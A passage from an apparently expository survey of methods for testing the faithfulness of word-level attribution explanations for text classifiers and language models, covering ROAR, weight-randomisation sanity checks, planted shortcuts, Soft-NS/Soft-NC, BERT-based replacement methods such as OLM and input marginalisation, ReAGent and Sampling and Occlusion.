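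Even with recursion, masking can reveal the correct label, because the scores explain that label. If the tester masks "bad" only in negative reviews, any "bad" that remains is a sign of a positive review, and the retrained model can learn this. Madsen and colleagues argue that such leaks can make a method look less faithful than it is, but not more. The test also still relies on retrained models, so it evaluates a method for a type of network and a task, and provides only indirect evidence about how faithfully the method explains one particular classifier.

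### Random weights and planted shortcuts

Some tests change the network's weights instead of removing parts of the input. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) is based on the idea that an explanation of a trained network should change if its weights change. For example, if the gradient is used to explain the linear function $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the explanation is $(w_1, w_2)$, which changes with the weights. The tester explains a prediction, replaces the weights with random numbers and explains it again. The tester can randomize all the weights at once, one layer after another until none of the original weights remain, or only a single layer.

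According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), one way to compare the explanations is Spearman's rank correlation. For $n$ features with no tied scores it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the change in the rank of feature $i$. A value near 1 means that the order barely changed, so the method cannot be describing what the network learned. A companion test trains a second network on shuffled labels and compares its explanations with those of the original.

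Passing the sanity check proves little, since freshly drawn random scores would also pass. Failing may not be conclusive either, because *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the task and the data. The 2018 work had found guided backpropagation, a gradient-based method, insensitive to the model's parameters, but the method passed the check on images with several objects where only one object determined the label.

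In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) test faithfulness more directly by creating examples in which they know which tokens determine the label. They add new tokens to the vocabulary, insert them into copies of real examples and set the labels of those copies by a simple rule. In one version, a single token determines the label. In another, that token determines the label only if a second special token is also present, and in a third the label depends on the order of two tokens. The copies make the dataset 20% larger. For the rules that involve two tokens, the researchers also insert one of the tokens alone into some ordinary examples, without changing their labels.

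They then check that the model uses the shortcut, with a test set where every example contains it. A model trained on the mixed data should be almost perfect on this set, while a model trained on the original data should do no better than chance. Their models scored at least 99.7% and 50% respectively. This is strong evidence that the planted tokens drive the predictions, so a faithful method should rank them at the top.

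Two measures show whether it does. With $g(x)$ for the $k$ planted tokens in example $x$, $\text{top}_k(x)$ for the $k$ highest-scored tokens and $D$ for the test set,

$$\text{precision@}k = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\frac{|\text{top}_k(x) \cap g(x)|}{k}$$

$$\text{mean rank} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\min\{r : g(x) \subseteq \text{top}_r(x)\}.$$

If a method ranks one of two planted tokens first and the other twentieth, its precision is 0.5 and its rank is 20. Precision alone doesn't show how far down the list the second token was. Bastings and colleagues found that a method that worked well for one network or shortcut often did not work well for another.

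This test avoids the circularity of removal tests, and Madsen and colleagues consider it the most valid of the alternatives to ROAR that they discuss. But they object that a model may behave very differently on examples with a planted shortcut than on ordinary ones. A token that determines the label by itself is also likely to be easier to find than evidence spread over a paragraph.

### Testing the tests

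Some of these tests disagree about which explanation is most faithful. In *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, Chan, Kong and Liang (2022) used four methods to explain one classifier's prediction for "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". Sufficiency ranked occlusion first and LIME last. The two swapped places under a test that counts how many words must be removed before the predicted label changes.

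To find out which tests to trust, they built sets of 8,000 pairs of explanations. One explanation in each pair came from LIME, occlusion or a gradient-based method, and the other consisted of random scores. They assumed that the real explanation was very likely the more faithful of the two. A test's diagnosticity is the percentage of pairs in which it rates the real explanation higher. They used three datasets with BERT and with a simpler convolutional network, and also counted the forward passes that each test needs:

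| Test | What it measures | Diagnosticity, BERT | Diagnosticity, convolutional network | Average forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-word flip | Whether removing the top word changes the label | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |
| Flip fraction | Share of words to remove before the label changes | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39.4 |
| Sufficiency | Drop in probability with only the top words | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
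| Comprehensiveness | Drop in probability without the top words | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Correlation | Match between scores and the effect of removing each word alone | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87.1 |
| Monotonicity | Match between scores and the output as words accumulate | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87.1 |

Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which had the highest average diagnosticity and needed only five passes. These two tests have only a small lead over monotonicity, and the main reason to prefer them is that they need fewer passes, especially on long texts. Correlation and monotonicity needed 193 passes for an average film review. The single-word flip did badly because removing one word rarely changes the label, so most pairs ended in a tie.

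Diagnosticity is a limited standard because telling a real explanation from a random one is easier than ranking two good methods, which is what researchers usually want to do. It also assumes that the real explanation in each pair is more faithful than the random one. This is uncertain, since Hooker and colleagues found that several basic gradient-based methods were no better than random on images. When a test gives the random explanation a higher score, the real explanation may be at fault. Diagnosticity doesn't remove the circularity either. Occlusion normally gets a perfect score on the correlation test because the test compares its scores with the same probabilities that produced them.

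### Controlling how much text remains

Newer tests use the importance scores themselves instead of selecting the top few words. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (Zhao and Aletras, 2023) introduced two of these tests, Soft-NS for sufficiency and Soft-NC for comprehensiveness. Huang and Chan examined them for decoder-only models, which generate text by predicting each token from those before it.

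Every token needs a score $s_i$ between 0 and 1. For Soft-NS, the tester keeps the token's embedding with probability $s_i$ and otherwise sets it to zero. For Soft-NC, the probability of keeping it is $1 - s_i$, so high-scored tokens tend to disappear. The tester then measures how far the model's probabilities for the next token have moved, using the Hellinger distance:

$$H(P, Q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\sum_i \left(\sqrt{p_i} - \sqrt{q_i}\right)^2}$$

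The distance is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 when they have no overlap. With $H_0$ for the distance after setting every embedding to zero, and $H_{\text{keep}}$ and $H_{\text{remove}}$ for the distances in the two procedures,

$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\, H_0 - H_{\text{keep}})}{H_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{H_{\text{remove}}}{H_0}.$$

Higher is better for both Soft-NS and Soft-NC. The comparison is unfair because a method's average score determines how much text remains. A method that gives every token a high score keeps most of the input under Soft-NS, so the output hardly changes. On film reviews with Llama, an openly available language model, random scores kept 80 words on average, while most real methods kept between 8 and 21. Random scores got a Soft-NS of 0.132, higher than integrated gradients' 0.089. The evidence of unfairness is weaker for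 Soft-NC, where random scores did no better than most methods.

Huang and Chan's solution is to raise every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen separately for each explanation so that the average equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Here $m$ is the number of tokens. Scores of 0.9, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 average 0.40. Squaring them lowers the average to about 0.26, and taking square roots raises it to 0.59, but neither changes their order. All methods then keep the same expected amount of text. The test is repeated for 19 values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95, with 15 random draws each, and the reported result is the area under the resulting curve. This takes 285 altered runs for each version of the test, compared with five for ordinary comprehensiveness.

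They compared eight methods and random scores on five datasets with the open models Llama and Mistral. Random scores now came last on the normalised Soft-NS with both models, which suggests that the correction works. None of the eight methods was clearly best.

The normalised Soft-NC results are less convincing. Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with attention, had the highest average for both models. It averaged 0.520 against the runner-up's 0.517 with one model, and 0.919 against 0.887 with the other. The second lead depended on a single dataset of yes-or-no questions, where values exceeded 2 because removing some tokens changed the output much more than removing all of them. Without that dataset, Grad-ELLM would have averaged 0.55, behind 0.57 for Value Zeroing, a removal-based method. Huang and Chan also chose how many network layers Grad-ELLM uses for each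 dataset and model by its results on these same tests, which gave it a further advantage.

Random scores did surprisingly well on the normalised Soft-NC, beating three real methods on average with one model and at least matching several with the other. In an example that Huang and Chan plot, the real methods beat random scores only when $\pi$ was above roughly a half. They can't tell whether this is because the model needs more context or because the methods rank the top words badly. Controlling the amount of text makes the comparison fairer, but the test still sets embeddings to zero, so the altered inputs are no more like normal text than before.

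## Replacing the removed word with likely alternatives

In 2020, two groups proposed replacing the removed word with words that could plausibly appear in its place. Both take these words from BERT, which keeps the altered sentences close to normal text, and average the classifier's output over many replacements. Harbecke and Alt called their method OLM, for occlusion and language modelling, and Kim and colleagues called theirs input marginalisation.

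### How the averaging works

Let $f(x)$ be the classifier's probability for the label, $x_{\setminus i}$ the sentence without word $i$, and $p(v \mid x_{\setminus i})$ the probability that BERT assigns to word $v$ in the gap. The OLM score is

$$r_i = f(x) - \sum_v p(v \mid x_{\setminus i})\, f(x_{\setminus i}, v).$$

To compute it, the analyst masks the word and runs BERT, which gives every word in its vocabulary a probability. The analyst draws 100 words according to these probabilities, puts each one in the gap and runs the classifier on the result. The average of the classifier's outputs estimates the sum in the formula, and the analyst subtracts this average from the original output.

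Harbecke and Alt applied this to the negative review "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending". BERT replaced "forced" with "familiar" nine times, "warm" four times and "cold" three times. The probability of "negative" stayed at about 1 with "familiar" or "cold", but dropped to 0.0007 with "warm". Many other replacements also reversed the prediction, so "forced" got a high score. Neither deletion nor any gradient-based method they tried gave it a high score.

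An OLM score therefore compares a word with the words that usually appear in its place, which can give odd results. In his thesis, Harbecke explains a positive prediction for "good film, but very glum". BERT replaced "glum" with "bad" in 26 of 100 draws, and the probability of "positive" fell from 0.98 to 0.003 each time. Those draws alone add about 0.25 to the score of "glum", which ends up as evidence for a positive review. The score is correct as a comparison, since "glum" is milder than "bad", but few readers of a heat map would guess this meaning. Harbecke also notes that replacing one word at a time cannot properly evaluate the structure "good … but … glum".

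A second measure, OLM-S, is the standard deviation of the classifier's outputs over the replacements:

$$s_i = \sqrt{\sum_v p(v \mid x_{\setminus i})\left(f(x_{\setminus i}, v) - \mu_i\right)^2}$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the average output from the first formula. OLM-S depends only on the word's position, not on the word itself. When a word's OLM score is near zero, OLM-S helps explain why. A low OLM-S means that no likely word in that position would have changed the output much, while a high one means that the position matters but the actual word happened to have an average effect.

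Input marginalisation uses the same average but measures the change in log-odds:

$$a_i = \log_2 \frac{f(x)}{1 - f(x)} - \log_2 \frac{m_i}{1 - m_i}, \qquad m_i = \sum_v p(v \mid x_{\setminus i})\, f(x_{\setminus i}, v)$$

Kim and colleagues compute the sum directly instead of drawing samples, and save time by skipping words with very low probabilities. They also extend the method to replace two words at once. BERT predicts one of the missing words, then predicts the other with the first filled in. The method weights each pair by the product of the two probabilities.

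Their example of why this helps is the second comma in "It's also, clearly, great fun." Replacing it with the padding token lowered the classifier's probability for "positive" from 0.979 to 0.890, a drop of 2.5 in base-2 log-odds, which is large for a comma. Under marginalisation, an unlikely replacement has little influence. Replacing the comma with "not" lowers the probability to 0.457, but BERT gives "not" a probability of only 0.002 there, so it lowers the average by about 0.001.

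### The first experiments

Harbecke and Alt wanted to know whether OLM produces different explanations from simpler methods. They scored every word in three datasets and calculated the correlation between OLM and each other method, sentence by sentence, before averaging:

| Method compared with OLM | Entailment | Film reviews | Grammaticality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Unknown-word token | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
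| Integrated gradients | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Input times gradient | −0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Deletion and the unknown-word token agreed more with each other (0.73, 0.64 and 0.35) than either did with OLM, so using likely replacements changes the explanations. The correlations don't measure whether the explanations improve. Deletion also had low correlations with integrated gradients (0.34, 0.37 and 0.18), only slightly higher than OLM's. Harbecke and Alt offer these results as a comparison. They argue for OLM mainly on theoretical grounds and say that no general evaluation for explanation methods exists.

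The grammaticality task is difficult for OLM because the classifier has to recognise ungrammatical sentences, which BERT rarely produces. In "John paid me against the book", BERT can replace "against" with "for", which repairs the sentence and reverses the prediction. Replacing a word in a correct sentence usually leaves it correct. Harbecke found that, among sentences the classifier labelled correctly and with high confidence, words had an average score of 0.275 in ungrammatical sentences and 0.038 in grammatical ones. Deletion and the unknown-word token showed the opposite tendency, because they break correct sentences. OLM can therefore locate a mistake, but it is little help in finding which words make a correct sentence correct.

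The formula also allows only one replacement for each word and keeps the rest of the sentence fixed. Harbecke points out that a preposition left in place restricts which verbs BERT can predict. The preposition was there because of the original verb, so part of the verb's information remains after the verb is removed.

Kim and colleagues tried to measure faithfulness with a deletion curve, replacing the highest-scored tokens with words drawn from BERT until 20% of the tokens had changed. Over 700 sentences from film reviews, the average area under the curve was 0.4972 for marginalisation, 0.5170 for the unknown-word token and 0.5284 for zeroing (lower is better). The differences are small, and the test fills gaps with BERT, the same model that marginalisation uses.

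Individual words that people had labelled neutral in sentiment had an average score of 0.053 under marginalisation and 0.175 under zeroing. This is at most evidence of plausibility, and a method that gives smaller scores in general would also do well on this comparison.

An additional experiment by Kim and colleagues shows how much the scores depend on BERT. They trained BERT further on film reviews and explained the same classifier again. The score of "film" in one sentence fell from 0.256 to 0.007, and the score of "movie" in another fell from 0.631 to 0.321. They regard this as an improvement because neither word expresses sentiment. But the classifier had not changed, and a likely reason for the lower scores is that BERT had learned to expect these words in reviews.

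### A comparison with plain deletion

Kim and colleagues compared their method with two fixed replacements but not with deleting the token and closing the gap. Pham, Bui and colleagues added deletion as a baseline in *Double Trouble*, where they explained BERT classifiers for film reviews, textual entailment and reading comprehension. They averaged over BERT's ten most likely words, which gave nearly the same results as the original method.

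They first ran the deletion curve twice, once deleting the top-scored tokens and once replacing each with BERT's most likely word. Lower areas are better:

| Method | Reviews, test deletes | Reviews, test replaces | Entailment, test deletes | Entailment, test replaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginalisation | 0.473 | 0.492 | 0.391 | 0.282 |
| Zeroing | 0.437 | 0.497 | 0.280 | 0.324 |
| Unknown-word token | 0.446 | 0.505 | 0.374 | 0.364 |
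| Deletion | 0.424 | 0.507 | 0.251 | 0.333 |

Marginalisation came first whenever the test replaced words and last in both tests that deleted them, where deletion came first. The same reversal appeared on film reviews when RoBERTa supplied the replacement words instead of BERT. Therefore, neither the original result nor the deletion results can show whether marginalisation is more or less faithful.

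The researchers then used ROAR, which retrains the classifier after removing the top-scored words. Lower accuracy is again better. On film reviews, accuracy was 92.62% with all words present. Removing the top 10% of words lowered it to 74.59% with deletion scores and 76.22% with marginalisation scores, compared with 89.22% after random removal. Deletion also did slightly better at 20%, with 68.94% against 70.07%, but marginalisation did better at 30%, with 66.54% against 67.89%. In a second version of ROAR, where BERT replaced the words, accuracy never differed by more than 0.6 points between the two methods.

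Only the difference at 10% was statistically significant (p = 0.037). With six comparisons, one such result could easily arise by chance, so it is weak evidence that deletion is better. The more informative result is that both methods did far better than random scores and about equally well, even though marginalisation takes many more forward passes.

Deletion also agreed better with human annotators. On film reviews, the F1 score, which combines the share of highlighted words that people had marked with the share of marked words that were highlighted, was 0.534 for deletion and 0.519 for marginalisation. On reading passages of about 300 tokens, the scores were 0.232 and 0.093. Marginalisation highlighted only 6% of the words in those passages, while people had marked 16%. Like Kim and colleagues' word labels, this comparison measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. Still, it removes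 one argument for marginalisation, because the more natural inputs did not produce more natural-looking explanations.

In the weight randomisation test, where a larger change in the scores is better, Pham and colleagues randomised only the classifier's last layer. On film reviews, 71% of the deletion scores changed sign, compared with 62% of the marginalisation scores. On entailment, 56% and 50% did. The average change in size was also greater for deletion, at 0.46 against 0.31 on reviews and 0.26 against 0.16 on entailment. Marginalisation tends to give smaller scores, which could explain some of the gap on reviews but not the gap on entailment, where the two methods' scores had the same average size before randomisation.

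One reason the researchers give for why realistic replacements did not help is that deleting a single word lowers the classifiers' accuracy only slightly, which leaves little for replacements to fix. Deletion lowered accuracy by 3.5 points on film reviews, 4.9 on entailment and 1.1 on reading comprehension, while replacing the word with BERT's suggestion lowered it by 2.2, 4.9 and 0.2 points.

This argument is reasonable but incomplete. Attribution scores come from changes in probability, but accuracy changes only when the predicted label changes. Zeroing the comma in "It's also, clearly, great fun" did not change the label but still produced a misleading score. The accuracy figures rule out large distortions in most sentences, but small ones could still affect the ranking of words.

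### Words the context gives away

The other reason is that the formula includes the original word among the replacements. When BERT gives that word a probability close to 1, the average output over the replacements barely differs from the original output, however much the classifier relies on the word.

The size of this effect follows from the OLM formula. Let $w$ be the original word and $p$ the probability that BERT assigns to it. Separating $w$ from the other candidates gives

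$$r_i = f(x) - p\,f(x) - \sum_{v \neq w} p(v \mid x_{\setminus i})\, f(x_{\setminus i}, v).$$

The probabilities of the other candidates add up to $1 - p$. If $\bar f$ is the classifier's average output over those candidates alone, weighted by their probabilities, the last term equals $(1-p)\bar f$. The score becomes

$$r_i = (1 - p)\left(f(x) - \bar f\right).$$

Both $f(x)$ and $\bar f$ lie between 0 and 1, so their difference can't exceed 1, and the score can't exceed $1 - p$.

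Pham and colleagues give the example of a review that calls a film "a good stepping stone" for its director. BERT predicts "stepping" with a probability of 0.9793, so the word can score at most 0.0207, even if replacing it with any other word would reverse the review's classification. For "hot" in "hot air balloons", BERT's probability is 0.9997 and the limit is 0.0003.

Predictable words are common. BERT's first guess was the original word 49% of the time on film reviews, 59% on entailment and 65% on reading comprehension. In those cases, BERT gave that word an average probability between 0.81 and 0.86, which limits the score to less than 0.2. Words that annotators had marked as important were also often predictable.

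This exact limit applies to differences in probability, as in OLM. Kim and colleagues use log-odds, where it does not hold. Suppose that BERT predicts a word with probability 0.9793, and that any other word would lower the classifier's output to 0.50:

| Original output | Average after replacement | Difference in probability | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.892 | 0.008 | 0.13 |
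| 0.9999 | 0.990 | 0.010 | 6.7 |

When the classifier's output is 0.90, the word still looks unimportant. At 0.9999 it gets a very high score, because log-odds magnify small changes near 1. BERT classifiers are often that confident, and the outputs for two of the film review examples in *Double Trouble* are 0.9996 and 0.9994. The paper's claim that marginalisation always gives predictable words a score near zero is therefore too strong for the log-odds version. Still, the scores of "hot", "air" and "balloons" stayed near zero through three randomisations of the classifier, so the problem does occur in practice.

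Harbecke anticipated this objection and defended the low scores. In his view, OLM measures how much information a word adds to the rest of the sentence, and a word that the context already implies adds almost none. This measure is coherent, but it concerns the text as much as the classifier. A network might depend entirely on the token "hot" and ignore "air balloons", and OLM would still score "hot" near zero. Pham and colleagues' objection therefore seems decisive for anyone who wants to know which words a classifier relies on.

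Pham and colleagues reject the obvious remedy of excluding the original word, which would leave $f(x) - \bar f$ as the score, because the remaining candidates may be very unlikely. In one example, BERT's next suggestions after the original word "stepping" are "rolling", with probability 0.005, and "casting", with probability 0.002, and "a good casting stone" is hardly normal text. At least for the most predictable words, excluding the original brings back the unfamiliar inputs that the method was meant to avoid.

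*Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (2025) describes another option, in which GPT-4o mini writes a grammatical but neutral substitute for each removed concept. This avoids replacing a word that has a strong meaning with the same word. However, someone has to decide what counts as neutral, and the paper acknowledges that this is ambiguous.

The limit has returned in more recent work on text generation. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, score each prompt token by how much it raises the log-probability of the model's response. They average over replacements for the token, as in marginalisation, but the replacement probabilities come from the language model under study. A model that writes from left to right doesn't directly give the probability of a word from both sides, so they derive it with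 Bayes' rule. With $P(r \mid x)$ for the probability of response $r$ to prompt $x$, the score is

$$A_i = \log \frac{P(r \mid x)}{\sum_v p(v \mid x_{\setminus i})\, P(r \mid x_{\setminus i}, v)}.$$

The sum in the denominator includes the original token, which contributes $p \cdot P(r \mid x)$, so the ratio is at most $1/p$ and the score at most $-\log p$. For a token with a probability of 0.9793, the maximum score is 0.021, almost the same limit as in OLM. Negative scores have no such limit, since another token might make the response far more probable. Shilpika and colleagues found that most tokens with scores near zero were easy to guess from the rest of the prompt. They use this to judge how well a model has learned from its training data.

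### Where realistic replacements helped

Removing one word leaves most of a sentence intact, but some methods remove many words at once. LIME, the surrogate-model method, deletes about half the words in each altered input on average. These deletions lowered the accuracy of Pham and colleagues' classifiers by 16 points on film reviews and 26 on entailment, so replacing words instead of deleting them could help more here than when only one word is removed.

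They modified LIME so that BERT's most likely word filled each gap, and compared the two versions on film reviews. These are the accuracies after retraining, where lower is better:

| Share of words removed | ROAR, original LIME | ROAR, LIME with BERT | BERT version of ROAR, original LIME | BERT version of ROAR, LIME with BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.5% | 74.0% | 78.1% | 74.1% |
| 20% | 75.3% | 72.2% | 73.4% | 70.4% |
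| 30% | 77.5% | 70.8% | 70.6% | 70.5% |

Using BERT's words as replacements improved the result in all six comparisons, although the last difference is negligible. The improvement under ordinary ROAR is more convincing because that test deletes words, which gives no obvious advantage to a method that replaces them. Agreement with human annotators fell slightly, from an F1 of 0.568 to 0.557.

These results suggest that likely replacements are worth using when a method removes a large part of the text. But deleting one word at a time still did better than LIME with BERT replacements. Under ordinary ROAR, its accuracies were lower, at 68.9% for 20% and 67.9% for 30%. Pham and colleagues think replacement might also be more useful for whole phrases, since removing several neighbouring words has a larger effect than removing one.

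### ReAGent: replacement for text generation

A model that writes text makes a new prediction for every token, and each prediction needs its own explanation, whereas a classifier makes only one prediction per input. Zhao and Shan (2024) adapted the replacement idea to text generation in *ReAGent* (Recursive Attribution Generator). The method needs only the model's output probabilities, so it also works on models whose internal parameters are not available.

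To explain why a model predicted a particular next token, ReAGent starts with random scores for the tokens in the context and repeats these steps:

1. Choose 30% of the context tokens at random.
2. Replace them with words predicted by RoBERTa.
3. Run the model and calculate $\Delta p$, the drop in the probability of the token being explained.
4. Add $\log\frac{1+\Delta p}{1-\Delta p}$ to the running total of each replaced token, and subtract the same amount from each token left in place.
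5. Convert the totals into positive scores that add up to one, using the softmax.

Suppose a round of replacements lowers the model's probability for "Nashville" from 0.7 to 0.1. The drop is 0.6, so each replaced token's score rises by 1.39 and every other token's score falls by 1.39. We can't tell from one round which replaced token caused the drop. But over many rounds, "Tennessee" will be among the replaced tokens whenever the probability drops sharply, while the scores of unimportant tokens will rise and fall about equally often.

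With the default settings, the process stops when RoBERTa can replace the lowest-scored 70% of the tokens and the original next token is still among the model's three most likely predictions. Zhao and Shan average the scores from three runs to reduce the effect of the random choices.

The limit of $1-p$ does not apply exactly to ReAGent, because it replaces tokens in groups and each token shares the credit for the effect of replacing its group. A milder version of the problem probably remains, because if RoBERTa predicts the original token, that token stays in the text although ReAGent counts it as replaced.

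Zhao and Shan tested ReAGent on six models from the GPT and OPT families, with 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters. They used Soft-NS and Soft-NC to compare it with LIME, three gradient-based methods and three attention-based methods on three text generation tasks. When they averaged the results by task and by model, ReAGent came first in 17 of 18 comparisons. On a task where one early word determines the answer, its average Soft-NC was 5.40, compared with 1.87 for the next best method, integrated gradients. These values are logarithms of the ratio to random scores, so zero means no better than random.

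The individual results are less one-sided, with ReAGent winning only somewhat more than half of them. They also vary with the settings. For the smallest GPT model, Soft-NC ranged from 1.48 to 4.01 depending on the number of runs, the number of steps and the share of tokens replaced, and the main comparison uses the highest value. Huang and Chan later found that these tests depend on a method's average score, which is another reason for caution.

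A bigger gap is that the comparison doesn't include ordinary occlusion, so it can't show whether realistic replacements made the difference. Occlusion might have been a strong competitor. *Noiser* (Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of tests on two of the same tasks with newer models. Occlusion scored higher on average than every gradient-based and attention-based method, and second only to the paper's own method, which adds a limited amount of noise to each embedding.

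The most direct evidence on replacements is in an appendix to the ReAGent paper, where Zhao and Shan replaced the tokens with random words from the vocabulary instead of RoBERTa's predictions:

| Model | Soft-NC, RoBERTa words | Soft-NC, random words | Steps, RoBERTa words | Steps, random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 354 million | 2.27 | 5.58 | 244 | 4,041 |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 5.11 | 8.17 | 239 | 4,379 |
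| GPT-J, 6 billion | 2.74 | 6.91 | 364 | 3,126 |
| OPT, 350 million | 3.14 | 3.95 | 108 | 3,776 |
| OPT, 1.3 billion | 4.66 | 7.51 | 265 | 4,291 |
| OPT, 6.7 billion | 7.49 | 9.43 | 259 | 4,878 |

Random words had the higher Soft-NC on all six models and the higher Soft-NS on four, so RoBERTa's words did not make the scores more faithful by these measures. They did let the process stop after roughly a tenth of the steps or fewer, which saves computation because every step is a forward pass through a large model. The comparison somewhat favors random words, because that version ran for many more steps and so based its scores on more data. Soft-NC also zeroes embeddings, which may be more like inserting random words than sensible ones.

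A test that keeps the text natural would suit ReAGent better. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) proposes a test in which a text generator fluently rewrites the highest-scored tokens until the model's prediction changes. The fewer tokens it has to change, the more faithful the explanation. This test avoids unfamiliar inputs, but it might favour methods that use language-model replacements, as Kim and colleagues' deletion curve did.

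ReAGent also explains each generated token separately, which is a problem when a model reasons in several steps. If a fact in the prompt leads to an intermediate result that then leads to the answer, the answer may depend directly only on the intermediate result. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, point out that the usual way of combining scores from methods like ReAGent counts only the prompt's direct effect on each output token, not its effect through earlier generated text.

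## Sampling and Occlusion: resampling the words around a phrase

Sampling and Occlusion (SOC) also draws replacement words from a language model, but it replaces the words around a phrase and keeps the phrase. It then removes the phrase from each altered sentence and averages the changes in the model's output. This average estimates the phrase's effect across different contexts, whereas ordinary occlusion measures its effect in one sentence. Jin and colleagues developed SOC to show how a network combines word meanings into the meaning of a sentence.

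### Scores arranged in a tree

Their explanations are trees, with single words at the bottom, phrases and clauses above them, and the whole sentence at the top. Each node has its own score. In a useful tree for "not interesting", "interesting" would have a positive score and the full phrase a negative one, which would show that the model reversed the sentiment when it combined the two words.

Jin and colleagues want the scores to have two properties. Non-additivity means that a phrase's score is not simply the sum of its words' scores. Occlusion already has this property. Context independence means that a phrase $p$ gets the same score in any two sentences $x$ and $\tilde{x}$ that contain it:

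$$\phi(p, x) = \phi(p, \tilde{x})$$

This matters because the tree should show how much each combination adds. For two neighbouring phrases $p_1$ and $p_2$, Jin and colleagues borrow a measure from game theory:

$$\text{surplus} = \phi(p_1 p_2) - \phi(p_1) - \phi(p_2)$$

The subtraction only makes sense if the score of $p_1$ doesn't already include the influence of $p_2$, and occlusion's scores don't meet this condition. In the earlier example, occlusion gave "interesting" a score of −1.5, "not" a score of −4 and the whole phrase a score of −2. Both word scores already include the negation, so the surplus is −2 + 1.5 + 4 = +3.5, as if combining the words had made the phrase more positive.

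### Why contextual decomposition depends on the context

*Beyond Word Importance* (Murdoch, Liu and Yu, 2018) introduced contextual decomposition, an earlier method for scoring phrases in LSTMs. It removes no words, and instead splits every vector $h$ that the network computes into two parts, $h = \beta + \gamma$, where $\beta$ comes only from the phrase and $\gamma$ includes everything that involves other words. The split begins at the embeddings and continues through each layer to the output, where the $\beta$ part gives the phrase's score.

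Layers that only multiply by weights and add are easy to split. Where an LSTM multiplies two lists of numbers together, the method removes every product that involves $\gamma$ from the phrase's share. The difficulty comes with activation functions, the non-linear steps between layers, because $\sigma(\beta + \gamma)$ doesn't separate into a phrase part and a context part. Contextual decomposition averages the effect of adding $\beta$ when $\gamma$ is present and when it is absent. Leaving out the constant bias terms, the new phrase part is

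$$\beta' = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\sigma(\beta + \gamma) - \sigma(\gamma)\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\sigma(\beta) - \sigma(0)\right].$$

The $\gamma$ in this formula comes from the particular sentence, so the phrase's score changes with its surroundings. Suppose that $\sigma$ turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged, and that a phrase contributes $\beta = 2$. The formula then gives the phrase a score of 2 in a sentence where $\gamma = 1$ and a score of 1 in a sentence where $\gamma = -3$.

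A later version, agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD), uses $\beta' = \sigma(\beta)$ instead, which removes $\gamma$ from this step. But it divides each layer's bias between the two parts in proportion to their sizes, so the context still affects the score. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) notes that contextual decomposition is only an approximation, partly because it may divide credit wrongly between a phrase and its interactions with other words.

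### The SOC algorithm

Jin and colleagues define the importance of a phrase by averaging over its possible surroundings. Let $c$ be the $N$ words next to the phrase $p$, and let $r$ be the rest of the sentence. With $s$ for the model's score before the softmax and $0_p$ for padding tokens in place of the phrase, the N-context importance is

$$\phi_N(p) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat{c} \sim P(c \mid p,\, r)}\left[s(p, \hat{c}, r) - s(0_p, \hat{c}, r)\right].$$

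The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over replacement neighbours $\hat{c}$, each weighted by its probability. If $N$ is large enough to cover the whole sentence, only the phrase stays fixed, and the result is the phrase's context-independent importance.

The average could come from real sentences in the training data, but most long phrases appear there rarely or never. SOC therefore samples the neighbours from a language model:

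1. Choose a phrase and mask the $N$ words next to it.
2. Draw replacements for those words from the language model, given the phrase and the rest of the sentence.
3. Run the classifier on the sentence with its new neighbours.
4. Replace the phrase with padding tokens, run the classifier again and subtract the second score from the first.
5. Repeat this for $K$ samples and average the differences.

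In their experiments, Jin and colleagues used an LSTM language model trained in both directions on the classifier's training data. They used 20 samples and 10 neighbouring words.

In "not interesting", suppose that the language model suggests "not", "very", "quite" and "really" as neighbours for "interesting":

| Sampled neighbour | Score with "interesting" | Score with "interesting" padded | Difference |
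|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | −2.0 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| "very" | 3.0 | 0.2 | 2.8 |
| "quite" | 2.2 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| "really" | 2.9 | 0.3 | 2.6 |

The average is +1.5. Occlusion gave −1.5 because it used only the first row. If SOC gives "not" a score of −0.7 over its own sampled neighbours, the surplus for the phrase is −2 − 1.5 + 0.7 = −2.8. The tree now correctly shows that combining the words made the phrase more negative.

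The score of "interesting" depends on how often the language model suggests each neighbour. If half of the samples were "not" and the other half were spread evenly over the other three words, the score would fall to 0.5. It would turn negative if the share of "not" rose above 62.5%. As with input marginalisation, changing the language model can change the explanation even when the classifier stays the same.

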